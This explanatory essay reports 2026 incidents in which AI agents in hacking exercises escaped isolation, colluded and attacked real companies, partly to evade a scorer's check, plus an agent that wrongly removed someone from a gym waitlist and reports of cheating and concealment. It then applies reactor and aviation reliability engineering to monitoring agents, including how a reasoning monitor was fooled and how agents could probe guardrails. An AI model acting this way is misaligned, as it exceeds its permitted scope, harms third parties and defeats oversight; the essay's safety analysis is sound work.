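In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies were running cybersecurity exercises in which an agent attacks a practice target to obtain a secret code, called a flag.

In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an internal software service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers.

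OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the exercises, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could evade this check, but Lu and Bengio (2026) point out in *AI Safety* that the scorer checked only the flag. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to help the group. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

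Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its own models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which the models attacked real organisations as if they were part of the exercise. It later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others of similar severity. All four happened in exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits.

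In the incident that most concerns Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found that the model dismissed evidence that its surroundings were real and pursued its task recklessly. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence in isolation judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence after only 1 percent of its actions.

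Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with an added reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. An instruction that works in a short test may therefore be much less effective during a long task, and these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

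The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. This rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the models were instructed to hack something and ran without the public versions' safeguards. But agents have also misbehaved in ordinary use. Lu and Bengio describe a man who asked a personal agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check permissions, removed the first person on the list, and could not undo it. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents within AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

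None of these failures was catastrophic, since the companies could investigate them and change their safeguards. But they show that agents will do harmful things to achieve harmless goals, such as passing a test.

### The case for general agents

The best argument for a general agent, apart from its usefulness, is that it can notice when its instructions no longer fit the situation, whereas a conventional program would carry on. In one of the incidents at Anthropic, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 broke into outside systems, came across the name of a real company, declared that company out of bounds and stopped. The older Claude Opus 4.7 had also recognised its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued. Nobody had written a rule for this situation, so stopping depended on the newer model's judgment.

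That judgment was unreliable. Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where the model recognised the company, for up to ten actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays. Given more actions, it would probably have stopped eventually if each one brought an independent chance of stopping, but it might have continued indefinitely if its decisions were closely linked. Anthropic does not know which is the case. A simple change to the instructions, offering a way to end a broken exercise without penalty, worked much better. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its original target.

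Supporters of gradual deployment argue that companies can find and correct failures while they are still small, before agents become more powerful. Some evidence supports this. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggests that the company would notice worse tendencies too.

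But a lower rate of observed failures may mean either that a system fails less or that its failures are harder to see. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, uses the distinction between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Training a model to pass tests for deception can make it more honest or better at deceiving the testers, and the second outcome turns an evident failure into a hidden one. METR likewise writes that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Gradual deployment works well for failures that people can see and survive, but it offers much less protection against a failure that stays hidden until it is catastrophic.

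Layered safeguards are meant to limit the harm when an agent's judgment fails. Lu and Bengio propose limited permissions, independent checks before consequential actions, and monitoring that the agent cannot influence. One of the checks could be a non-agentic predictor that estimates an action's consequences. Anthropic tested its existing safeguards against the three main incidents and found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, while those that screen autonomous actions in its coding tool would have blocked two.

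However, a monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. This is a common-cause failure, since the same bad argument led both the agent and the monitor to fail. A layer adds the most protection when it does not rely on the agent's account of its actions.

### Can engineers specify what an agent should do?

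Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields, including detailed specifications of what a system should do. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that entered the sun's corona. These devices have to work the first time. Their designers know exactly what they must do and in what conditions, and can calculate their performance from the properties of their parts. The designers then check those calculations against detailed measurements from many tests, and any mismatch reveals something they had overlooked.

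Byrnes thinks this method cannot be applied directly to a general agent's most valuable work. One example is an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. The AI would be valuable because it could work out what to do when nobody else knew.

Byrnes sees the engineers' kind of understanding as the bare minimum for AI, because AGIs must behave well the first time they get a chance to seize power irreversibly. The specification would presumably have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and Byrnes says he does not know how to write or test such a specification.

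Byrnes argues that it isn't enough for developers to specify what an AI must not do, such as break the law. A capable AI will find loopholes in the letter of any list of prohibitions, however long. If it reliably follows the spirit of the list, the list could just say "Don't do bad things." Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will follow either the letter or the spirit.

Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can test each version before building a slightly stronger one. Byrnes replies that no safe test resembles a world with millions of AGIs that can invent new technologies and coordinate with one another. Similarly, if the worry is that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it does not help to test one a tenth as powerful and then gradually larger ones.

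Several commenters on the essay thought engineers could still achieve a lot with narrower properties. One proposed making a single call to a language model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compared this to testing a car at low speed on a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be very reliable there, but it isn't robust, because it could fail when driven fast in cold rain. Language models can likewise be reliable at a specific task, but years of work have not produced one that nobody can trick into breaking its rules.

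Another commenter suggested that a data centre full of agents allows redundancy. If 99.9 percent behave well, they might keep the rest in check, as institutions do with unreliable people. The OpenAI incident is strong evidence against relying on this. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

The more promising suggestions concern the agent's surroundings. One commenter recommended engineer Nancy Leveson's accident-prevention methods, in which designers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that make them possible. If lightning would destroy a device, for example, the system must keep the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Another commenter pointed out that engineers don't need to predict what an AI will do to limit its electricity and computing power, or to build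 an off-switch with no network connection.

Byrnes's argument is convincing about the choices an agent makes, but it is much weaker against requirements like "This machine has no route to the internet," which are precise and which engineers can check without understanding the agent. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The OpenAI case is harder because those agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a service they had permission to use. Isolation therefore has to withstand an agent that looks for weaknesses.

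It also greatly limits what the agent can do, since an agent without outside connections cannot book a class, deal with a client or look anything up. A commenter who had worked on large cloud systems added that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further gain requires far greater sacrifices than the last, partly because designers must leave out features that are too complicated to prove correct.

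An off-switch avoids much of this drawback, but somebody has to use it in time. According to Lu and Bengio, OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised communication between agents in late May but did not recognise what it meant. The company's broader investigation began on July 19, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face.

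## A simple safety system beside a complex one

An automatic off-switch can shut a nuclear reactor down even if staff don't notice a danger in time. Reactors have had such switches for decades, but the reliability target for a reactor is so strict that no one can show that a single complex system meets it. Engineers get closer to the target by adding a second, much simpler system that can also shut the reactor down.

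### Two ways to shut down a reactor

Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, works out in round figures how reliable a nuclear plant's protection must be. Many national regulators want all releases of radioactivity from a plant, added together, to happen less than about once in a million years. Some faults, such as losing the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year, so the protection may fail at most about once in 10 million demands. But engineers cannot justify claiming that a single system fails less often than about once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, however carefully they build it, because one mistake in its requirements or manufacture can disable all its duplicate parts at once. Meeting the target therefore takes two systems that work in different ways.

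Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it does more than shut the reactor down, such as testing its own hardware. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, recall that nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults. The requirement was instead a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10^-3. The secondary system is hard-wired, with fixed circuits and no software.

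Each system also runs as four copies, any two of which can trigger a shutdown (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*). This protects against broken hardware but not faulty software, because all four copies contain the same programming mistakes.

The simple system also protects against fewer faults. A British minister told Parliament that the computer system would protect against all faults, and the simple one only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). Relying on the software alone for the rarest faults can be acceptable. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the software fails once in 1,000 demands, the fault goes unprotected once in 10 million years.

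### Why the two probabilities do not multiply

Multiplying two systems' failure probabilities is correct only if one system's failure makes the other's no more likely. Under that condition, two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million. Welbourne describes claims based on this kind of multiplication. The French credited one computer system with a failure probability of 10^-4 and a supporting one with 10^-2, and treated them as independent. Canada's Darlington plant had two computer systems, each credited with 10^-4.

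Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

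Most of the programs, 23 in all, were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would be about 127 such inputs if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair, a program from Virginia failed 323 times in the million tests and a program from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. In fact the Californian program failed every time the Virginian one did, so using it as a backup would have prevented none of the Virginian program's failures.

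Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and other programmers overlooked one of these two cases. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made mistakes that others had made. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce such failures.

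The usual explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on 1 percent of 1 percent of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than multiplication suggests. In general,

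chance both fail = (chance A fails) × (chance B fails) + covariance

The covariance measures the extent to which inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B. Assessors rarely know its value, but in this example it accounts for 99 percent of the probability that both fail.

Supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied that some of these critics had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that they had studied one small problem, and that several versions might still be more reliable than one. An experiment with AI programmers supports both the finding and the warning. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five AI coding systems running various models, and accepted 48 programs in three languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million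 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many contained the same geometrical error. To find the smallest circle around three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst trios still failed 419 times. Diversity helps, but it is hard to know in advance how much. A British government study group reached a similar view in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998). The group judged claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when they rest on complete independence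 between two programs.

### A second system that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities for the two systems. For the simple system, they use the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail, rather than how often it fails. They call a system perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran, even if it doesn't meet every detailed requirement in its documents.

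Let pA be the chance that the complex system A fails on a random demand, and pB the chance that the simple system B is imperfect. The reactor goes unprotected only if both systems fail. A perfect B never fails, so this can happen only if B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

chance both fail ≤ chance that A fails and B is imperfect

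B's perfection or imperfection is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. Knowing that B has a fault somewhere does not tell anyone whether today's demand is one that A gets wrong. For given values of pA and pB, the two events are therefore independent, and

chance both fail ≤ pA × pB

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the step with two urns. One urn holds all the demands the reactor could face, and the black balls are the demands that A gets wrong. The other holds all the programs that B's developers might have written, and the black balls are the flawed programs. A draw from one urn doesn't affect a draw from the other. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, by contrast, all the programs faced the same draw from the urn of demands, and some demands were hard for many of them.

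Suppose that A fails once in 1,000 demands and that assessors are 99 percent sure B is perfect. The bound is then

10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5

This figure is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99 percent chance that the pair will never fail, and a 1 percent chance that it will fail as often as A does alone.

Confidence in perfection comes mainly from simplicity and machine-checked proof. Littlewood and Rushby think values of pB between 10^-2 and 10^-4 are credible, though they admit that nobody has experience assessing such a number. One failure in testing disproves perfection, and engineers must then replace the system. Zhao and colleagues found that, on the most cautious assumptions, even endless successful tests do not raise confidence in perfection, because a program with a tiny failure rate would pass them too.

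They therefore propose a weaker standard, "quasi-perfection", for a system whose failure probability is too small to matter in practice. A reactor might face 100 demands in its lifetime, so a failure probability of 10^-4 would give the system a 99 percent chance of never failing. But this probability is added to the bound for the pair, which would rise from 10^-5 to about 1.1 × 10^-4 with the other numbers unchanged. A strict target therefore requires a much stricter definition of quasi-perfection.

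### Doubts that affect both systems

Assessors can only estimate pA and pB, and one piece of evidence can change both estimates. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, assessors should also worry about B, whose developers may have made the same mistake. Multiplying the two estimates would then make the pair look safer than it is.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for mistakes common to both systems, and assuming that any such mistake makes both fail. The bound becomes

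chance both fail ≤ C + (1 - C) × pA × pB

They suggest 10^-5 for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failures. The example above then gives about 2 × 10^-5. Improving A and B hardly helps after that, because the limit now comes from what people may have misunderstood about the reactor. If pA and pB were both 10^-4, their product would be 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5, a hundred times worse than Welbourne's target of 10^-7.

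Littlewood and Rushby accept that C may be too pessimistic, because it mixes real shared faults with links between beliefs. They describe an alternative that Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 percent sure that pA is below 10^-4, and 90 percent sure that pB is, can be 85 percent sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. This method avoids choosing a value for C, but it leaves a 15 percent chance that the true failure rate is higher, with no limit on how much higher.

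### The price in false alarms

A second system that can shut down the reactor can also do so for no reason. This is the main way the arrangement reduces capability, because every false alarm stops useful work. False alarms can happen at any time, not just in the emergencies when a missed shutdown would matter. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that a monitor is good enough at catching failures if its chance of being imperfect is one in 1,000. If a false alarm has serious consequences, the chance that the monitor has a fault that causes one may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise false alarms.

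On an aircraft, a false alarm can itself be dangerous. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second, rejected the reading as impossible and reset part of the electronics, but the reading was correct. The monitor had worked as designed, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect.

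Suppressing false alarms can also block real ones. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the warning computer used its readings only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who think the designers probably added this rule to prevent false alarms, would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. That would have revealed the problem much earlier and seldom raised a false alarm.

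### When the system cannot simply stop

An aircraft in flight needs a safety system that can keep flying it. In the Simplex pattern, developed by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, a monitor watches an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe and hands control to a simple, trusted one before the situation becomes unrecoverable. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. In the example, engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct, but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, then quickly check whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list always comes out sorted, however faulty the fast program is.

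A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list. Sha proposes checking only whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state from which the simpler, trusted controller could recover. If it would, the advanced controller stays in control. The Boeing 777, for example, has an advanced flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The advanced controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

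The monitor has to act while a rescue is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. Braking can no longer prevent the crash. A monitor that waited for a violation would act too late, so engineers have to calculate in advance which states still allow a rescue. They can do this for some physical systems. In 2016 an F-16 pilot passed out in a turn and the jet fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

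This arrangement suits AI well because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, checking the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check when the main controller changes. A company could retrain its model every month and keep the same safety argument, whereas a record of testing the model itself would have to start again each time. The trusted controller can also be far less capable than the model, because it only has to maintain or recover safety (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026).

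The advanced controller may take the system only into states from which engineers have certified that the trusted controller can keep it safe. A cautious certificate therefore leaves much of the advanced controller's ability unused, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They try to loosen this restriction by switching among several trusted controllers. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the backup controller with checks while the system runs, so that the backup can be a powerful controller too.

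### What carries over to AI agents

An AI system first needs a safe state, or a trusted controller that can keep it safe. Many agents have a safe state, because not sending a message or not running a command usually harms nobody. It is less clear whether an agent has one when it is halfway through moving a hospital's records or runs a service people cannot do without.

A simple safety system must also be able to detect the hazard in time. A flight computer can calculate how many seconds remain before impact, but there is no equation for the harm an agent's next email will cause. Some dangerous actions are still easy to recognise. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, a rule against publishing anything outside the test would have stopped it, whatever the package contained. As with the reactor, a simple check covers only part of the danger, and this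 one would also block harmless actions, such as those of an agent whose job is to publish software.

The checker must also be simple enough that it might be perfect, which rules out a neural network that judges whether an agent's actions look harmful. Such monitors have known failures, like the one that accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything around it was simulated, so pB equals 1 and the bound is just pA, the failure rate of the agent alone. A neural monitor may still catch most bad actions, but its value depends on how often it fails on the same cases as the agent. The covariance therefore matters again, and the experiment with AI-written programs suggests that the overlap can be large. Voting among several answers from one model has the same weakness. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes an approval gate for agents that change cloud computing systems, acknowledges that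 software can strictly enforce the approval procedure but that the judgment that a change is sensible remains probabilistic.

Unlike a reactor, an agent can search its guardrail for weaknesses. The derivation assumes that A is no more likely to fail when B is flawed. An agent that probes its guardrail and misbehaves only after finding a flaw violates that assumption. The chance that both fail could then be as high as pB, or one in 100 in the example, instead of one in 100,000. This possibility is realistic, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to evade a check. Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the trusted one. For an agent, engineers would also have to stop it from studying the guardrail or make a much stronger case that the guardrail is perfect.

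The pattern works best where a trusted method already exists for the dangerous part of the job. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating critical engineering work, lets AI agents propose actions and uses validated programs as the trusted tier, such as an algorithm for avoiding other aircraft. Ordinary rules decide between them. Engineers can also prove properties of the software around an agent, such as which files the agent can access. There is no trusted algorithm for running a company, so the only simple backup for an agent that runs one is to stop the agent.

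### "Safe use of AI" or "safe AI"

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want the whole field to pursue "safe use of AI", in which engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and build protection around it, rather than "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy. They call aligning opaque models an intractable problem. Further training suppresses bad outputs, but a language model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare, and training will always miss some. They want regulators to judge whole deployed systems instead of models, and to require or reward outside monitoring, separation between parts and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses.

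Bloomfield and Rushby's case is strongest for systems with a definite purpose, such as planning deliveries. Engineers can list what might go wrong with such a system, work out how rare each failure must be and design checks to match. The case is weakest for general agents. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is hard to specify a correct result for a general agent, or to check for one, and that checking a language model's work will often take more AI. Their longer report is less absolute, saying that both approaches have merit and that most real designs will combine them. That seems the better position, since an imperfect guard will miss fewer dangerous actions if the agent rarely attempts them.

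Bloomfield and Rushby are sceptical about existential risk from AI and call the focus on it a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture. They believe that artificial general intelligence is remote because current technology is far from real intelligence. They also argue that humanity owes its power more to cooperation, society and culture than to intelligence. They worry more about people working together with systems slightly better than today's.

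Both arguments have weakened since they were published in October 2025. Agents' success rate on the Remote Labor Index has since risen sixteenfold, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. These facts make it unwise to rely on such systems being far off or unable to cooperate, though neither shows that an existential catastrophe is likely.

They also argue that an existential threat would call for massive assurance even if it were unlikely, yet regulators pay most attention to trivial tests and to protections inside the models. They write that the real defences would lie outside the AI system, and give "coordinated destructive resistance" as an example. Such resistance is a last resort for people who have already lost control, and nobody can test it thousands of times beforehand, as engineers can test a reactor's shutdown system.

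## Narrow tools

A simple safety system can protect a complex one only if engineers know which dangers it should look for. Limiting the AI system to one bounded task can make those dangers easier to list.

### Why a bounded task is easier to make safe

Designers of a program that marks suspicious areas on breast scans can start by listing the hazards. The program could miss a tumour, mark healthy tissue, attach its marks to the wrong patient's scan or fail to run. The list is short because the program's only output is marks on an image.

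The designers can then write a requirement for each hazard, such as a limit on the share of tumours above a certain size that the tool may miss. Testers can check this requirement because biopsies and later scans show which patients had cancer.

The tests can also resemble real use, because hospitals have large archives of scans from the machines the program will be used with. Each scan is a separate case that doesn't affect the next. These conditions are close to those under which failure-free tests are good evidence of reliability.

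The last step is to consider how much harm a failure could still do. If a radiologist also reads every scan, one mistake by the program will usually do little damage, and even a serious one affects only one patient. The program can therefore be allowed to fail much more often than an aircraft's flight controls.

All four steps depend on the conditions of use staying the same. If the hospital buys a different scanner, the old tests may no longer be representative. If it lays off the radiologist, the same mistakes become more dangerous even though the program hasn't changed.

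### Lacking an ability and being told not to use it

A company could instead take a general model and instruct it to only read scans. On ordinary scans, the two systems might behave identically. But the general model still has its other abilities, so the short list of hazards is correct only if the model follows the instruction on every input.

In tests by SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates AI models for biological risks, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in test sets on pathology and molecular biology. On the questions they did answer, both scored higher than an unreleased model that SecureBio was evaluating. The answered questions may have been easier, but both models clearly had substantial knowledge of biology, and anyone who gets past the refusals gains access to it.

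Restricting a general model's outputs works better than instructing it, because the restriction rules out some hazards. If ordinary software accepts only one of five codes from the model, the model cannot send an email, whatever a user types. The model is still difficult to test, because its answers might depend on anything in the input, including signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name. A small network that has never learned language cannot recognise that a name is invented, which makes its test results easier to trust.

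### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

The best-studied narrow tool of this kind is an early version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained neural networks totaling less than three megabytes to imitate the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues then tried to prove in *Reluplex* (2017) that the networks give sensible advice.

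There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude band. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. The network then scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each network has 300 artificial neurons in six layers between its inputs and outputs, and about 13,000 adjustable numbers.

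Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. These are seven of them:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
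| Other aircraft directly ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Other aircraft directly ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |

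To prove a property, the program searches the stated range for a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property. If the program shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range. Testing cannot establish this; engineers had earlier run the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but by the rule of three, even a run with no failures would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 500,000.

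The search is hard because of the neurons. Each one adds up its weighted inputs to get a number x, and then outputs

max(0, x)

The neuron is "on" if x is positive and "off" otherwise. Fixing each neuron as on or off reduces the network to linear equations, which the standard simplex method can solve. But 300 neurons have 2^300 possible on-off patterns, or about 2 x 10^90, so the program cannot try them all.

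Reluplex mostly avoids choosing a pattern by letting neurons break the max rule temporarily and repairing them one at a time. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes one input x and adds the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, -x). Suppose we want to know whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5.

1. Reluplex sets the network's output to 0.5, so it raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 as well.
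2. That neuron's own input is still 0, which breaks the max rule, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
3. The network's input x must then be 0.5 too. The second neuron receives -0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Everything now fits, and x = 0.5 is the answer.

Bounds can show that no such input exists. Suppose we ask whether the same network can ever output more than 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second is always off, so the answer is no. In a larger network, the bounds are often too loose to answer the question. If Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times without success, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often settled all the others.

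The first property alone still took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits. The two false properties failed for different reasons. The last one in the table revealed a real discrepancy with the original lookup table, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. The other was a poor requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which the researchers decided was acceptable when the other aircraft is far away. Even with five inputs and five outputs, people did not fully know what they wanted until the prover found a counterexample.

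The proofs also cover only the network's advice. They do not show that an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision, or that its sensors will report the right distance.

### How far the proofs reach now

Provers have become much faster. In 2017, a successful proof of the first ACAS Xu property took 2.7 hours on average. In the latest annual competition, the prover PyRAT needed at most about two seconds for each of the first 28 ACAS Xu cases (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Some of the gain comes from graphics processors, and some from better ways to calculate bounds through the whole network.

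The networks have also become larger. VGG-16, an image classifier in the competition, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. These are results for the winning prover, α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify | 27 | 11 | 22 |
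| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Two small text classifiers | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, but these two have only two or three layers and label about 60 percent of images correctly. Another prover, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That result is hard to interpret because ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark leaves out nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof.

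The main obstacle is probably specifying the inputs, rather than the size of the networks. For ACAS Xu, engineers could write "the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead" as a range of inputs, but nobody can write a range of pixel values that covers every picture of a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to one image do not change its label. A network can be robust around a thousand test images and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat.

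The text classifiers in the table have the same problem. Each receives a list of 30 numbers that a separate language model has calculated from a sentence. The prover checks a box of values that contains the numbers for several rewordings of the sentence. It does not check the language model or any rewording that falls outside the box.

Making a network easier to prove robust can make it less accurate. One image classifier design labelled 84 percent of test images correctly when its developers trained it to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, but only 57 percent when they trained it to resist changes of up to 8/255.

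The provers make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and 3,164 correct ones. Vibecheck, which came second, had 3,108 correct answers and no detected errors, but by the rule of three its error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. The judges may also have missed some false proofs, because they usually discover one only when another prover finds a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a simple, separate program can check.

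### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the rules cover systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) and systems that work together with people (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. It expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety, so learned components don't get a lower safety standard for being new.

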